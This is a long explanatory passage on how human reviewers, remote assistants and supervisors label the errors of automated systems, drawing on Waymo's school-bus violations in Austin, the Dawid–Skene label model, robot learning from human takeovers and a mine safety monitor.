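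Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so a question and its answer spend about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. The agent also has to look at the scene, understand the question and respond. This probably takes much longer, but Waymo has published no figure for it.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox), asking 14 questions about their remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, is based on the companies' replies. All seven refused to disclose how often remote workers help their vehicles.

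Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much of the driving depends on people or calculate the agents' error rate. One wrong answer about a school bus would be a poor record in 50 such questions and a good one in 50,000.

The reported delays vary. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 milliseconds one way, with a worst case of 500. Nuro gave 200, and Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. That threshold applies more directly to Tesla, whose remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph, than to a Waymo agent answering a yes-or-no question for a stationary car.

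The Senate report suggests two possible reasons for the wrong answer in Austin. The agent may not have held a US driver's licence, or a slow connection may have delivered an outdated picture. Both seem unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's overseas agents need only a local licence and have a slower connection. The connection could still have been slow at that moment, since the reported delay is a median. But the NTSB describes the stop arms as extended when the bus stopped and still extended when the car passed, so an image a few seconds old should have shown them too.

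Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." Markey's office regards the Austin incident as evidence against such assurances. A car can reject a wrong answer only if it can detect the error. If an agent tells it to drive into a wall, it can refuse because its sensors detect the wall. But the car asks about a bus's signals when its software has low confidence in its own reading of them, so it has little basis for overruling the reply.

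### One answer to a leading question

The prompt asked in a single question whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is correct if either part is false, so it would be an ambiguous training label. The object could be a city bus, a school bus with its signals off, or something else.

A wrong "No" would be even worse as a training label, because it would mark images of flashing lights and extended stop arms as "no active signals". Waymo's description of remote assistance does not cover whether agents' answers become training labels, and neither the NTSB nor Markey's office reports whether they do. If Waymo does train on the answers, its engineers would need to check them first, and could use the car's own recording to do so. The car got its closest view of the stop arms as it drove past them, so a program that reviewed the later frames, as Waymo's Critic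 does for driving behaviour, might have caught the wrong answer.

The question also suggested an answer, "Yes", for the agent to confirm. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion, as some of the annotators described earlier did, so the suggestion does not explain the agent's mistake. The traffic is a more plausible influence. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the agent replied, and someone glancing at the scene might have concluded that nobody needed to stop. This is speculation until the NTSB reports what was on the agent's screen.

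A better prompt might ask what the lights and the stop arm are doing, and include "I can't tell" as an option. The agent would then have to look for the arm before answering, and would abstain rather than guess if the image was unclear. Waymo has not described the choices its agents get, but NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, asked the company how it designs changes to the agents' interface.

A correct answer about a school bus can quickly go out of date, because the driver may switch on the red lights a second after an agent truthfully reports that they are off. The car should therefore treat "No" as true only for the moment it was given and keep checking for a stop arm as it moves. A stricter rule would keep the car in place until the arm retracts or the bus leaves, whatever the agent replies. This rule would have prevented the violation in Austin, but it would also leave a car stuck behind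 a broken-down bus with its arm out. A person could handle that case separately, without having to answer within seconds.

### A repair for a different fault

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the January incident. On 22 September 2025, one of them came out of a side street in Atlanta, stopped for a school bus, and then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about it. The agency noted in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

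Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

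By this account, the cars had often recognised the bus and stopped or begun to stop for it, and the error was in the prediction and decision that followed. In those cases, a label reading "school bus, lights flashing" would have added no information. The repair instead gave staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over keeping out of its way. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

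The Austin Independent School District found the update inadequate. Its lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since the company announced the update in a letter of 5 November, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software, which weakens them as evidence against the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo declined. In early December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the company's view that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

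Waymo and the district also collected data together. In early December, the district provided a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a Waymo statement that describes the work as collecting data on light patterns and conditions.

This was a close to ideal source of labels, because the people operating the lights and arms knew their exact state at every moment and nobody had to judge it from an image. But the coverage was narrow, since a car park has no oncoming traffic, children crossing or other drivers ignoring the signals. Recording light patterns also helps only if the car misreads the lights, and Waymo had traced the fault behind the recall to something else. Waymo has not reported whether it retrained a classifier on the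 recordings. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed.

In a later incident, on 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, according to Education Week (2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year. They included the one on East Oltorf Street and, two days after it, one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

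The East Oltorf Street violation had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo described in the recall. The software may have been working as repaired, with the car waiting for the bus until a person told it that the signals were off. Even a completely fixed decision rule can lead to the same violation if it receives wrong information. NHTSA seems to have considered this possibility early. On 3 December, weeks before the violation, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance involved in an incident.

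On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). According to the agency's filing, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

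The query does not establish that the repair failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, and the available counts differ. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the filing, notes that NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district, while Reuters reports 19 violations there. Ten months earlier, the district's own count had reached 24. The counts may differ partly because some are of citations and others are of recorded violations.

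### Cameras on the buses

Most of these violations came to light through cameras that the Austin district installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras, which belong to neither Waymo nor the regulator, record vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. The district reports violations to the police, who issue citations.

The school bus's camera system is a second oracle for the question the car sent to the agent, and it has much better evidence. It records passing vehicles when the bus's stop arm is out, so nobody has to judge the state of the signals from across a road. It also shares no software, training data or staff with Waymo. Its recordings arrive too late to stop the car, but in time to correct a training label or check an agent's answer.

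The cameras supply corrections for only one kind of error, because they record cars that passed when they should have waited but never cars that waited unnecessarily. A car whose classifier was trained on these cases alone could end up stopping for every yellow vehicle. The video also doesn't show why a car passed, since the recalled fault and the agent's wrong answer look the same from the bus.

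Selective labelling also affects where violations are reported. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, while Atlanta's reports depend on someone catching a violation as it happens. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations. The Los Angeles district told Education Week that it had documented none, which may reflect better driving there or less recording.

Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March." A citation requires a recording or a witness and then a decision by the police, so a violation can go uncited. The first event that Waymo later linked to the recalled fault produced no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

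The statement is still somewhat credible because of Austin's cameras. The district counted 24 violations in roughly five months of school. At that rate, there would have been about 20 more in the four or five school months between the end of March and early November. A fall to zero is very unlikely to be due to chance if the cameras, the district and the police kept working as before. The cars may drive better, Waymo may route them away from buses, or the agents' procedures may have changed. Waymo has not published enough to distinguish between these explanations.

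It is harder to tell whether the cars are worse than people. Human drivers pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to survey-based figures in Education Week. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly calculates that they are perhaps ten times worse.

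The cameras in Austin record a little over 7,000 violations a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of that. Waymo's cars would match human drivers if they made up 0.7% of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus, and would be worse if their share was smaller. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number needed to make this comparison, how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public.

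Hafezizadeh credits the cameras with reducing repeat offences among human drivers, and Koopman puts the repeat rate at 2%. Each driver learns only from their own citation. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a single recorded violation could in principle lead to a fix for all of them, but only if the company identifies the cause correctly.

### Would a second answer have helped?

One remedy is to ask two agents and let the car pass only if both reply "No". Suppose an agent shown a bus with active signals wrongly replies "No" 2% of the time. If two agents err independently, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases, or one in 2,500 instead of one in 50.

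Two people looking at the same image will not err independently, however. If p is the chance that one agent is wrong and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always err together. With p at 2%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Both agents wrong | Roughly one case in |
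|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 420 |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 98 |
| 1 | 2.00% | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint mistake six times as likely as it would be if the agents erred independently. At 0.5, the second agent prevents only about half of the errors. Nobody has published the correlation for Waymo's agents, but there is reason to expect a substantial one, because both would receive the same pictures and the same question. If glare hid the lights or passing traffic made the bus look inactive, both would be misled. Showing the second agent the first one's answer would raise the correlation further.

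Requiring a second agent would also cause more needless waits and extra work. If agents wrongly reply "Yes" about an inactive bus 2% of the time, requiring two "No" answers raises the share of needless waits to about 4%, assuming independent errors. This seems worthwhile, since the usual result is a short delay. The extra work would be small if the rule applied only to questions about school buses and similar hazards, which are probably a small part of what agents handle.

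Article 14 of the EU's AI Act forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027.

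As in the bus example, the rule requires agreement before the more dangerous action, so one doubtful person can prevent it. Judging separately removes one source of correlation between the two people's answers, because neither can simply adopt the other's conclusion. Both can still be wrong if a blurred photograph resembles the wrong man to everyone who looks at it. People matching faces often have time to find a second photograph or check where the person was, but an agent advising a car in traffic does not.

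Different evidence would help the car more than another opinion on the same image. Suppose school buses broadcast the state of their stop arms, and the signal failed to arrive one time in ten. If those failures were independent of the agents' mistakes, a car that needed both a "No" from one agent and no signal from the bus before passing would wrongly pass in 0.2% of cases. That is slightly better than using two agents with a correlation of only 0.1, even though the broadcast is five times as likely to fail as an agent. Koopman mentions a simpler option that needs no new equipment on the buses, which is for the cars to avoid the bus positions that online tracking apps already show.

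## Human corrections of a robot as noisy evidence of its errors

A person who supervises a robot can label its errors by taking the controls when it goes wrong. Unlike the remote agent in Austin, who answered a question that the car had chosen, a supervisor decides when to step in, so the labels come from moments when the robot seems to be failing. These labels are harder to interpret because a takeover records the person's action without identifying the robot's error.

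Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what corrections reveal about an agent trained in a simulator. In their example, a driving simulator has no emergency vehicles. A car trained in it will drive on confidently when an ambulance approaches, because its features don't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without.

Retraining the car on a correction would not solve this. A car that learns from being made to pull over for an ambulance will also pull over on an empty road. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore used the corrections to predict where the agent is likely to err, so it can ask for help there. This works only if the errors correlate with something the agent can detect, such as the size or colour of nearby vehicles.

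Let s be a situation as the agent represents it, and π(s) the action it has learned for s. Several real situations x may correspond to the same s. Let A(x, a) be 1 if action a is unacceptable in x, and 0 otherwise. Then s is a blind spot if A(x, π(s)) = 1 for at least one x that corresponds to s.

### Interruptions, silences and mismatches

By this definition, one justified interruption proves that s is a blind spot. A lack of interruptions is much weaker evidence that s is not one, because the supervisor may have watched the car only when no ambulance was there.

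Suppose that 10% of situations are blind spots, and that each visit to a blind spot has a chance c of ending in an interruption. After n visits without one, Bayes' rule gives

P(blind spot) = 0.1(1 − c)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − c)ⁿ + 0.9]

If c is 20%, ten silent visits lower the probability from 10% to 1.2%. If c is 2%, because ambulances are rare, the same ten visits lower it only to 8.3%. An inattentive supervisor reduces c further, since an interruption requires the danger to be present and the supervisor to react to it.

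Demonstrations add a different kind of noise. If the person drives while the agent only compares their actions with its own, a difference may indicate an error, but both actions may be fine, since a car can often pass an obstacle on either side. Counting these harmless differences as errors falsely labels safe situations as "blind spots". A person can remove these false labels by reviewing each mismatch afterwards, but this takes more work.

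### Combining labels that disagree

Each situation can thus collect several conflicting labels. A majority vote combines them badly, because one interruption should outweigh many silences. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which uses only the labels to estimate how often each labeller is wrong and needs no known correct answers.

In the Dawid–Skene model, each item i has an unknown true class zᵢ, and a share pₖ of all items belongs to class k. Labeller j has a table of rates eⱼ(l | k), the probability of answering l when the truth is k. The model assumes that, once the true class is fixed, the labellers' answers are independent. Therefore

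P(zᵢ = k | labels) ∝ pₖ · Πⱼ eⱼ(lᵢⱼ | k)

where lᵢⱼ is labeller j's answer for item i. Neither the classes nor the rates are known, so the method alternates between them. It starts with each item's share of votes as the probability that the item is an error, and uses these probabilities as weights to estimate the labellers' rates. Then it recomputes the probabilities from the formula, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

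Suppose three people label five moments in a robot's log, with 1 for "error" and 0 for "fine":

| Moment | A | B | C | Starting probability of error | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 77% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 77% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 36% |

The starting probabilities add up to 5/3 errors among the five moments, so the estimated share of errors is 1/3. Labeller A marked all of that 5/3, a detection rate of 100%, but also marked 4/3 of the remaining 10/3, a false-alarm rate of 40%. B marked 2/3 of the 5/3 (40%) and 1/3 of the 10/3 (10%), and C has the same rates. For moment 5, where A disagrees with the other two, the formula gives

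error: 1/3 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.12

fine: 2/3 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.216

and 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.216) is 36%. Three more rounds raise this to 41%, 49% and 58%, so the method ends up siding with A against the majority. Counting how often each person agrees with the majority would not have singled A out, since all three do so on four moments out of five. What favours A is that B and C each missed an error that the other caught. Five moments are of course far too few to trust the result.

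The method fails when labellers share a mistake. Suppose the robot erred at moments 1, 2 and 5. A marks all three, but B and C mark only 1 and 2, missing 5 because of glare on the video. The vote on moment 5 is the same as before, but one round now lowers the estimated probability that the robot erred there from 33% to 7%. B and C agree everywhere, and the model has no explanation for this except that both are accurate, so A's correct answer counts as a false alarm. Adding more people who watch the same video would make this worse.

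The model can also fail when there are too few labellers. With two labellers and two classes, the data provide three independent frequencies for five unknown rates, so many solutions fit equally well. Three labellers provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. The model also assumes that a labeller is equally reliable on every item of a class, though some errors are much harder to spot than others. If most labellers are worse than chance, the estimates can be right except that the two classes are swapped.

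In the blind-spot study, the repeated labels come from one oracle's repeated visits, so a single table of rates covers them all. For corrections, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at zero because their oracle never interrupted an acceptable action. But repetition does not help against a consistent mismatch. If a demonstrator always passes obstacles on the left and the agent would always pass on the right, every visit produces the same false label.

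### Two games with a hidden feature

The experiments used two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the modified version that represented the real world, some fruit on the right half of the screen was bad, and the agent lost 100 points if it was directly under it. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It had learned to fly high, but it should fly low near copper pipes, where it lost 100 points for flying high. The agent could not detect the kind of fruit or the material of the pipe.

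The oracle was a program that had learned the changed game, and no people took part. It judged each action by how much worse it was than the best one. A strict version accepted only the best action, and a lenient version rejected only the more serious mistakes. After combining the labels, the researchers trained a random forest to predict blind spots in situations that the oracle had not labelled. They oversampled the blind spots, which were rare, and set aside 30% of the data to choose the threshold for asking for help.

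They compared Dawid–Skene with a majority vote and with a classifier that received all the raw labels. Dawid–Skene did much better than both on randomly chosen situations. On demonstrations, it also did well with the strict oracle but only matched the majority vote with the lenient one. These comparisons covered feedback with mismatches, where the method can help most, so they don't show how much it helps with corrections.

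Feedback on random situations gave nearly perfect predictions in Catcher with the strict oracle (F1 above 0.99). A real supervisor would not label situations at random, so the table shows the more realistic kinds of feedback. The Catcher scores are for unlabeled situations, and the percentages show how often the agent asked for help in FlappyBird.

| Feedback | Catcher F1, strict | Catcher F1, lenient | FlappyBird reward, strict | FlappyBird reward, lenient |
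|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 | −198 (20%) | −186 (23%) |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.45 | 0.15 | −151 (25%) | −373 (5%) |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 | −147 (21%) | −125 (14%) |

In FlappyBird, an agent that never asked for help scored about −317, and one that always asked scored about 13. With corrections from the lenient oracle, the agent made up 58% of that difference while asking 14% of the time. This is a useful improvement, but the agent still made many serious mistakes.

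Reviewing the mismatches made the labels more accurate, but with the lenient oracle the agent did worse than if it had never asked. An expert flies low long before reaching a copper pipe. The agent would have flown higher at that point, which was still acceptable, so the review labelled those early situations safe. Without the false labels that had kept it cautious, the agent stopped asking there and flew on into situations that no demonstration had covered. Corrections avoid this problem because the agent acts until someone stops it, so the labels cover the situations its own choices lead to.

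### People who cannot answer yet

The simulated oracle always had an answer, but people sometimes need to see several similar cases before they can decide. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, give the example of someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other". Most pages are easy to label, but one sells basketball jerseys. The labeller abstains on it and on the next few like it, then settles on a rule for all pages about sports clothing. Huang and colleagues call settling on the rule an epiphany, and cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues (2014) in which people labelling documents behaved this way.

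In their model, each new case from an undecided group has a probability β of producing the epiphany, after which the person can label the whole group. The person abstains 1/β times on average, which is 20 times if β is 5%. At that rate, it takes 59 cases to have a 95% chance of a decision. Huang and colleagues proved that a learner that chooses its own questions still works with such an oracle, but needs extra queries, which grow in proportion to 1/β in the worst case. With several undecided groups, the number of extra queries is roughly the number of groups divided by β.

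Whether the wait matters depends on how hard the doubtful cases are to tell from the other class. In one simulation, a learner had to tell the digit 5 from other digits. When the oracle could not at first label 3s, which resemble 5s, and β was very small, the learner failed to reach its target of 4% error within 13,000 queries. When the oracle could not at first label 1s, which are easy to separate from 5s, the learner reached the target with far fewer labels than random selection needed, whatever the value of β.

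Huang and colleagues suggest showing people a screenful of similar cases at once, which might help them settle on a rule without using a query for each case. Their model treats that decision as permanent. Real labellers can change their minds, so it seems sensible to revisit the labels they gave before settling on a rule. A robot's supervisor can't go back this way during a shift because the robot keeps moving, so a supervisor who is unsure will often give no correction.

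### Asking again about suspicious labels

Dawid–Skene needs several labels per item, which many teams can't afford. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) starts with one label per item and asks again only where a label looks wrong. In its software repair setting, a person reports a bug and answers up to 20 questions about whether the program's output is right for a given input, and a decision tree learns from the answers to recognise the bug. The tree is an automated oracle trained by a human one. Because it learns from so few examples, one wrong answer can distort it.

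Kapugama's method, ISONOISE, works as follows:

1. It removes one test from the training set, adds a slightly altered copy labelled by the current tree, and retrains the tree.
2. It checks whether the new tree disagrees with the person's label for the removed test. It does this with 20 altered copies, and treats the label as suspicious if more than 15 of the trees disagree.
3. It trains another tree on the unsuspicious tests only.
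4. It goes through the suspicious tests, worst first, and asks the person again if this tree contradicts their label or predicts that the test exposes the bug.
5. When an answer changes, it corrects the label, retrains and starts again.

On 552 buggy programs, with 30 runs each, ISONOISE found over 67% of the wrong labels for most programs. It was better at finding failures that the person had marked as correct (a median above 70%) than the reverse (above 60%). The number of repeat questions was only slightly higher than the number of wrong labels. At the highest noise level, more than half of the repeat questions concerned a label that really was wrong. (Kapugama gives that level as 20% in the description of the experiment and 30% in the results.)

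These numbers are encouraging, but the experiment also simulated the person, by flipping correct labels at random points and assuming that every repeat answer was right. Someone who misunderstands what the program should do will give the same wrong answer twice, and may mislabel similar tests so none of them looks suspicious. Kapugama argues that people look more closely the second time, and also suggests asking a colleague or consulting another program that does the same job correctly. Either would guard better against a consistent mistake.

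### Robots that learn from takeovers

Several groups now retrain robots on human takeovers during real tasks. The robots run vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, people supervised a fleet and stepped in when a robot was failing, and the shared model retrained continuously on the results. Three hours of this raised the success rate from 57.1% to 80.0%. Adding 80 hours of ordinary human demonstrations to a comparable model's training data raised its rate only from 57.6% to 61.2%. The three hours are clock time and several robots probably worked in parallel, so the difference per hour of data is smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, corrections of a robot's own mistakes seem to improve a model far more per hour than further demonstrations of the task done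 well.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 96 robots on five tasks, including folding clothes and packing phones into boxes. Training on takeovers raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. On the harder tasks, though, training on takeovers from a single robot could make the model worse, perhaps because it adapted to one workplace and one operator's habits.

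The robots then practised on their own, while people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The program took the last few seconds before each failure, searched for similar moments in successful attempts, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments. This raised the average success rate to 97.3%. Six people who controlled the robots by hand succeeded 16.7 percentage points less often, or about 81% of the time, which was also the robots' approximate success rate after training on takeovers. The match may be a coincidence, but a robot that copies people's movements can be expected to have trouble outperforming those people.

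*Learning While Deploying* (2026) also found limits to copying corrections. Sixteen robots collected about 60 hours of experience in four hours. On four long tasks, such as making tea or juice, training with a standard takeover method raised the average score from 0.68 to 0.73, but the score for tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. The paper gives variation between human corrections as a likely reason. A method that also learned from the outcome of each attempt reached 0.91.

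Human corrections are often no better than the robot actions they replace. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots. All were familiar with remote control, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The remainder isn't an error rate, because the robot's action can be just as good as the human's, but it makes a fixed false-alarm rate of zero look unrealistic for human supervisors. Some corrections replace an action that was fine, as also happens when reviewers check mostly correct outputs.

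*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) marks every human correction as a good action, although it acknowledges that even experts are inconsistent and that stepping in disrupts the task. The paper describes robots from the company Physical Intelligence that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without supervision and 360 with human takeovers, and the number of boxes assembled per hour doubled. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, instead treats takeovers as data of mixed quality.

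Robot-hours are a poor measure of human effort. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) counts all the time people spend, including idle watching. One operator supervised four robots for 6 to 8.5 hours to collect 600 recordings, or 36 to 51 seconds of the operator's time per recording. The 300 demonstrations needed to get started took 32 hours, more than six minutes each. These figures leave out the work of preparing and debugging the method's simulation.

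A robot can do useful work while it learns under human supervision. In *Mulligan* (2026), the robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks while the robot was still learning. The robot also tends to need fewer takeovers as it learns. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method called Sirius.

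### What a takeover leaves out

A takeover comes after the error, often well after it. The people in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. If a robot misjudges the edge of a box and gets stuck four seconds later, the images at the moment of takeover show a stuck robot, and the misjudgement is earlier in the recording. A failure label locates the error no more precisely. Yu and colleagues search a three-second window that ends just before the failed attempt does, which is a reasonable guess at where the trouble began.

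The start and end of a takeover are unreliable too. People hesitate or jerk the controls when they first take over, so Yu and colleagues discard the start of each takeover. People may also hand back control late. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that the recording then includes situations the robot could already handle, which dilutes the correction.

A takeover also doesn't identify the cause of the error. Suppose a robot reaches for the wrong carton in a shop and a person steers its arm to the right one. The robot may have misread the packaging, misunderstood the instruction or aimed badly. For the robots of Yu and colleagues, the label is a set of 16 numbers at each step, one for each joint and gripper, with 30 steps a second. It contains no class such as "oat milk". A network that maps images directly to movements can train on these numbers without anyone knowing the cause, and the training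 may also correct a perception error. A system with a separate classifier still needs someone to label the recording, as in the Zoox case. The gains reported above are in completed tasks, so they don't show how many misclassifications the retraining removed.

Silence is the most ambiguous signal, because the supervisor may approve, be looking at another robot, be unsure, or expect the robot to recover by itself. Ramakrishnan and colleagues recorded all silence as "acceptable", which was safe only because their oracle never missed anything. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius uses takeovers as evidence of how far people trust the robot, while another method, RLIF, uses only the start of a takeover, as a penalty for what the robot had just done. RLIF doesn't need the person's own action to be good. Amin and colleagues rate the robot's unsupervised actions by whether they brought the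 task closer to success, so they don't have to interpret silence.

The falling takeover rates are similarly ambiguous, because the robot may have improved or its supervisor may have become tired or too trusting. *Training in Deployment* (2026) therefore presents the drop it reports during one session as a sign of less work for the supervisor, not as a separate measure of the robot's ability. To estimate how often the robot was right when nobody stepped in, a team could have a second person review random stretches of video without takeovers, with time to pause and rewind.

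## Human reviewers and the retraining of a safety monitor in a working mine

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the retraining and four-month field trial of a camera system that looks for breaches of safety rules in an underground mine. Human reviewers check the system's output by choosing an answer from a fixed list, unlike a robot's supervisor, who takes the controls without naming the error. Engineers have retrained the system on the reviewers' corrections.

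### From a camera to a rule number

The system works in two stages. A small detector, YOLOv11, examines one frame per second from each camera and discards frames in which it finds nobody. When it finds a person, the system sends three frames from a three-second window to MonitorVLM-v2, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. The model returns a single token that stands for one of the mine's 35 safety rules or for "no violation".

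Its predecessor, described in *MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), worked offline on recorded video. The single-token output makes live monitoring practical. Models that first wrote out their reasoning took 3.8 to 6.4 seconds per window, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 seconds for a single token. Leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.66 percentage points on average.

What a reviewer sees depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The system measures this with Shannon entropy:

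H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of answer y. H is zero if one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If H is below 0.001, the reviewer sees only the most probable answer and confirms or rejects it. Otherwise the reviewer sees the three most probable answers. This threshold is strict. If only two answers have any probability, the first needs about 99.99% of it for H to stay below 0.001.

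According to Wu and colleagues, a person must confirm every prediction before the system records it. This probably applies only to reported violations, since ten cameras produce up to 288,000 three-second windows a day. In that case, nobody checks confident predictions of "no violation". If the first detector misses a worker, the model makes no prediction about that worker.

The reviewer's label is a rule number, which is quicker to check than a written explanation. If the model suggested only one rule, a reviewer who rejected it would have 35 others to choose from, so a list of three helps when it includes the correct rule. In a test on 862 events, the model's first answer was right for 602 (69.84%). Wu and colleagues report that the three-answer list recovered another 247. They seem to count an event as recovered whenever the list contained the correct rule, so a reviewer would have to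 pick the correct rule every time to match this result.

The test set is also a poor guide to how many false alarms reviewers would face. It contained 732 violations and only 130 harmless events, and the model flagged 75 of the harmless ones (58%) as violations. Real footage mostly shows people breaking no rules, so a false-alarm rate near 58% would overwhelm the reviewers, but the 130 harmless events were probably unusually hard cases.

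### Four rounds of corrections

Before the field trial, inspectors reviewed older clips and clips from a pilot at the mine. In each of four rounds, they looked at high-entropy predictions and typical failures, corrected the labels, and added 500 verified samples to a training set that had started with 13,079 events. Accuracy rose from 69.84% to 77.21%, while an unchanged model stayed near 69.90%. Retraining with the inspectors' 2,000 samples, which enlarged the training set by about 15%, removed roughly a quarter of the errors.

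This is a good result for a modest number of labels. The comparison with the unchanged model shows that the test did not simply become easier. However, the study did not compare the retrained model with one given 2,000 randomly chosen clips from the same mine, so the result doesn't show how much the focus on errors contributed.

It is also unclear which events the final figure of 77.21% covers. With 862 events, 665 correct answers would give 77.15% and 666 would give 77.26%, so the figure must be an average of several runs or come from a different test set. If the engineers drew new test clips from the same cameras and days as the new training samples, part of the gain could come from training on the same scenes.

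Wu and colleagues don't report how often the inspectors' labels were wrong. Their training method, SymPO, gives the model a reward of +1 for the labelled answer and −1 for any other. Before the four rounds, SymPO had raised accuracy from 60.21% to 69.84%, mainly because the model missed fewer violations. If the engineers also used SymPO on the corrections, every wrong label would reward the model for choosing a wrong rule and penalise it for choosing the right one.

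### Ninety-six violations

The field trial came after the retraining and used the finished model, so its counts don't measure what the retraining achieved. The system watched ten cameras around the clock for four months. Two inspectors watched the same cameras in rotating shifts that covered 18 hours a day. Between them, the system and the inspectors found 96 confirmed violations:

| | Inspectors found it | Inspectors did not |
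|---|---|---|
| System found it | 25 | 64 |
| System did not | 7 | unknown |

The system found 89 violations, 2.78 times as many as the 32 the inspectors found. This is the relevant comparison for the mine's managers because it shows how much the system adds to their existing routine. But it exaggerates the difference in skill, since no inspector was watching for six hours each night. If violations were spread evenly over the day, about 22 of the system's 89 fell in those hours. That leaves about 67 during the inspectors' shifts, or about 2.1 times as many as the inspectors found.

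The system detected 89 of the 96 violations that somebody found, or 93%. Nobody can calculate its true miss rate, because the bottom right cell of the table is empty.

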